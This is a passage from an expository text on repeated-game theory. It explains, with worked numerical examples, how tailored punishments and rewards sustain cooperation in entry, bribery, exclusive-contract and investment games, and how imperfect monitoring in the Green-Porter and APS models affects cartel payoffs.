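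With simultaneous moves, any punishment starts in the next period, as part of an equilibrium that already gives the punishers a reason to carry it out. After R, by contrast, Player II must give up 2 within the current period to punish, and only a later reward can compensate her. Because both players always get the same payoff in the coordination game, rewarding her also rewards the player she has just punished.

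Extra severity, which was harmless in Abreu's setting, can do harm here because a harsher second period after R and r removes player II's reason to act.

The problem remains if player II can punish both deviations. In another version of the game, she can answer R′ either with ℓ′, which gives each player 4, or with r′, which gives player I −2 and herself 0. Mailath and colleagues interpret this as a firm deciding whether to stay out of a market (L), enter on a small scale (R) or enter on a large scale (R′). The incumbent can fight either kind of entry, but fighting a large entrant reduces its payoff by 4 instead of 2.

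The incumbent will fight a large entrant only if the second-period payoff is then 5, the highest possible. The entrant then gets a total of 3, less than the 4 it gets by staying out. If the same 5 followed a fight with a small entrant, that entrant would get 5 in total and would enter. The second period therefore has to be better after a large entry than after a small one, because the incumbent loses more by fighting a large entrant.

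### Two punishers who compete for the reward

In the other 2004 example, the punishers' interests conflict. Player I can cooperate, which gives him 1 and players II and III 10 each. Or he can offer bribes of x to player II and 10 − x to player III, where x is a whole number from 0 to 10. Players II and III then decide simultaneously whether to accept. If at least one accepts, player I gets 10, and each player who accepted gets the amount offered. If both refuse, all three get nothing.

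In a single play, player I offers bribes and the others accept. Any division of the 10 between them can be an equilibrium outcome.

Now suppose the players play twice and want player I to cooperate in the first period. His second-period payoff is 10 in every equilibrium, so the other players can deter him only by refusing his bribe. If he cooperates, he gets 1 + 10 = 11. If he offers a bribe, he gets 0 + 10 = 10 when both other players refuse it, but 20 when even one accepts.

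Player II will refuse a bribe of x only if she gets at least x in the second period, and player III will refuse 10 − x only if he gets at least that much. If the second period cannot depend on the bribe, each of them must expect 10 there, because player I could offer either one the full 10, but together they can get only 10. A public signal cannot help, because an average of divisions that each add up to 10 also adds up to 10.

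The solution is to let the reward depend on the bribe. If both refuse in the first period, player I offers the same bribe in the second and they accept it, so each gets what he or she turned down. If only one accepts in the first period, the other gets the whole 10 in the second.

Mailath and colleagues also study an infinitely repeated version, in which tailored rewards lower the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation. Player I has two ways to cooperate. Both pay him 1, but one gives 20 to player II and the other gives 20 to player III. The players can use a public draw between the two to divide the 20 in any proportion, in expectation. A player who accepts a bribe gets nothing in later periods.

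If the reward for refusing is always the same, the best choice is an equal split of the 20 available, worth 10 to each player. A player who could take a bribe of 10 then refuses it only if 10δ ≥ 10(1−δ), so δ must be at least 1/2. If the split can depend on the bribe, δ of at least 1/3 is enough. At δ = 0.4, for example, a player who turns down a bribe of 10 needs an average of 15 afterwards. A fixed reward would have to give 15 to both players, or 30 in all, which is more than the 20 available. When the split depends on the bribe, the two players' requirements always add up to 15, because the bribes add up to 10.

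The same problem arises when a firm pays customers to sign exclusive contracts that keep out a cheaper rival. Suppose there are two buyers, and the rival stays out if either signs. The firm earns 3 from each buyer if it keeps its monopoly, and each buyer gains 4 if the rival enters. The firm can afford to offer one buyer up to 6, which is more than the 4 that buyer would gain from entry, so a buyer may be tempted to sign.

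If the buyers' only reward for refusing is free entry in every later period, they can resist such offers when δ is at least 1/3. If the buyer who turned down the larger offer later receives the firm's whole profit of 6 per period, a δ of at least 1/4 is enough.

### Small slights and insulting offers

Tailored punishments can take a surprising form. Mailath and colleagues consider two players who each decide whether to invest at a cost c. If both invest, they create value B, and player 1 offers player 2 a share. If player 2 refuses, both lose what they invested. If the game were played only once, she would accept any positive offer, so player 1 would offer almost nothing, and she would therefore not invest.

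Take c = 1, B = 4 and δ = 1/2. Suppose the partners respond to every low offer by never investing again. Player 2 then has no reason to refuse an offer, so player 1 could keep nearly the whole 4 once, for an average payoff of 1.5 after his investment cost. He has no incentive to do this only if the regular offer to player 2 is at most 1.5.

With two kinds of punishment, player 2 can get 2. If player 1 offers at least 1 but less than 2, she accepts, and the partners never invest again. If he offers less than 1, she refuses, and in the next period they invest again and he offers 2. Player 1 averages 1 by offering 2 every time. If he offers exactly 1, he earns 2 today and nothing afterwards, which is also an average of 1. If he offers less than 1, he loses 1 today and earns 1 per period afterwards, an average of 0.

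Player 2 would refuse an offer below 1, because it would not cover her investment. She would not refuse an offer of 1.9, because the later reward for refusing is too small to make up for losing it. So a slightly unfair offer ends the partnership, while a very low one leads to a costly standoff, after which the partnership returns to normal.

With these figures, a single punishment is enough once δ reaches 3/5. If players are sufficiently patient, a small difference in future payoffs outweighs a gain today. Mailath and colleagues therefore criticise the literature's focus on patient players, which lets economists ignore the order of moves even where it matters.

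### When nobody knows who deviated

Players can tailor a punishment to a deviation only if they can see what happened. In a model by Edward Green and Robert Porter, firms choose outputs secretly and see only the market price, which also depends on random demand. A low price may mean that a rival has cheated or that demand was weak. If the firms ignored low prices, each would cheat, so they must respond with price wars even when no one has cheated.

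Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found that firms in this model can reach their best symmetric equilibrium with only two outputs and two sets of prices. One output begins the best symmetric equilibrium and the other begins the worst. The last price and the output the firms were supposed to produce determine which of these equilibria they start next. David Pearce, quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010), explains that the firms do not use milder punishments more often because they would then have to punish after prices that are weaker evidence of cheating.

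Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, calculates how much such mistakes reduce payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that Karabegovic uses. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, a defector gains 1, and the players see only a good or a bad outcome. Suppose the good outcome has probability 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.6 if one defects. If the players defect forever after the first bad outcome, each gets only about 1.05 at δ = 0.9, and the payoff falls towards 0 as δ approaches 1.

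The players do better if a public draw decides whether cooperation ends after a bad outcome. At δ = 0.9, it needs to end with a probability of only 2/9, which raises each player's payoff to 5/3. That is the most the players can get if they always act alike, however patient they are. As δ rises, they can end cooperation less often, but they lose more when it ends.

In this game a bad outcome is equally likely whichever player defects, so it gives no evidence of who defected. Making one player pay the other after a bad outcome would discourage the payer from defecting but encourage the recipient to defect. If each player's action produced separate evidence, the player with the bad result could compensate the other. With these figures, a payment of 1/(0.9 − 0.6), or about 3.33, would offset the gain from defecting, and sufficiently patient players would average the full 2 each, because the payments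 only move money between them.

Very patient players do not need payments. *Repeated Games II* (Levin 2006) describes a folk theorem by Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin for players who see only noisy public evidence. The theorem requires, among other things, evidence that can distinguish one player's deviations from another's. The players can then favour one player in later play instead of punishing everyone.
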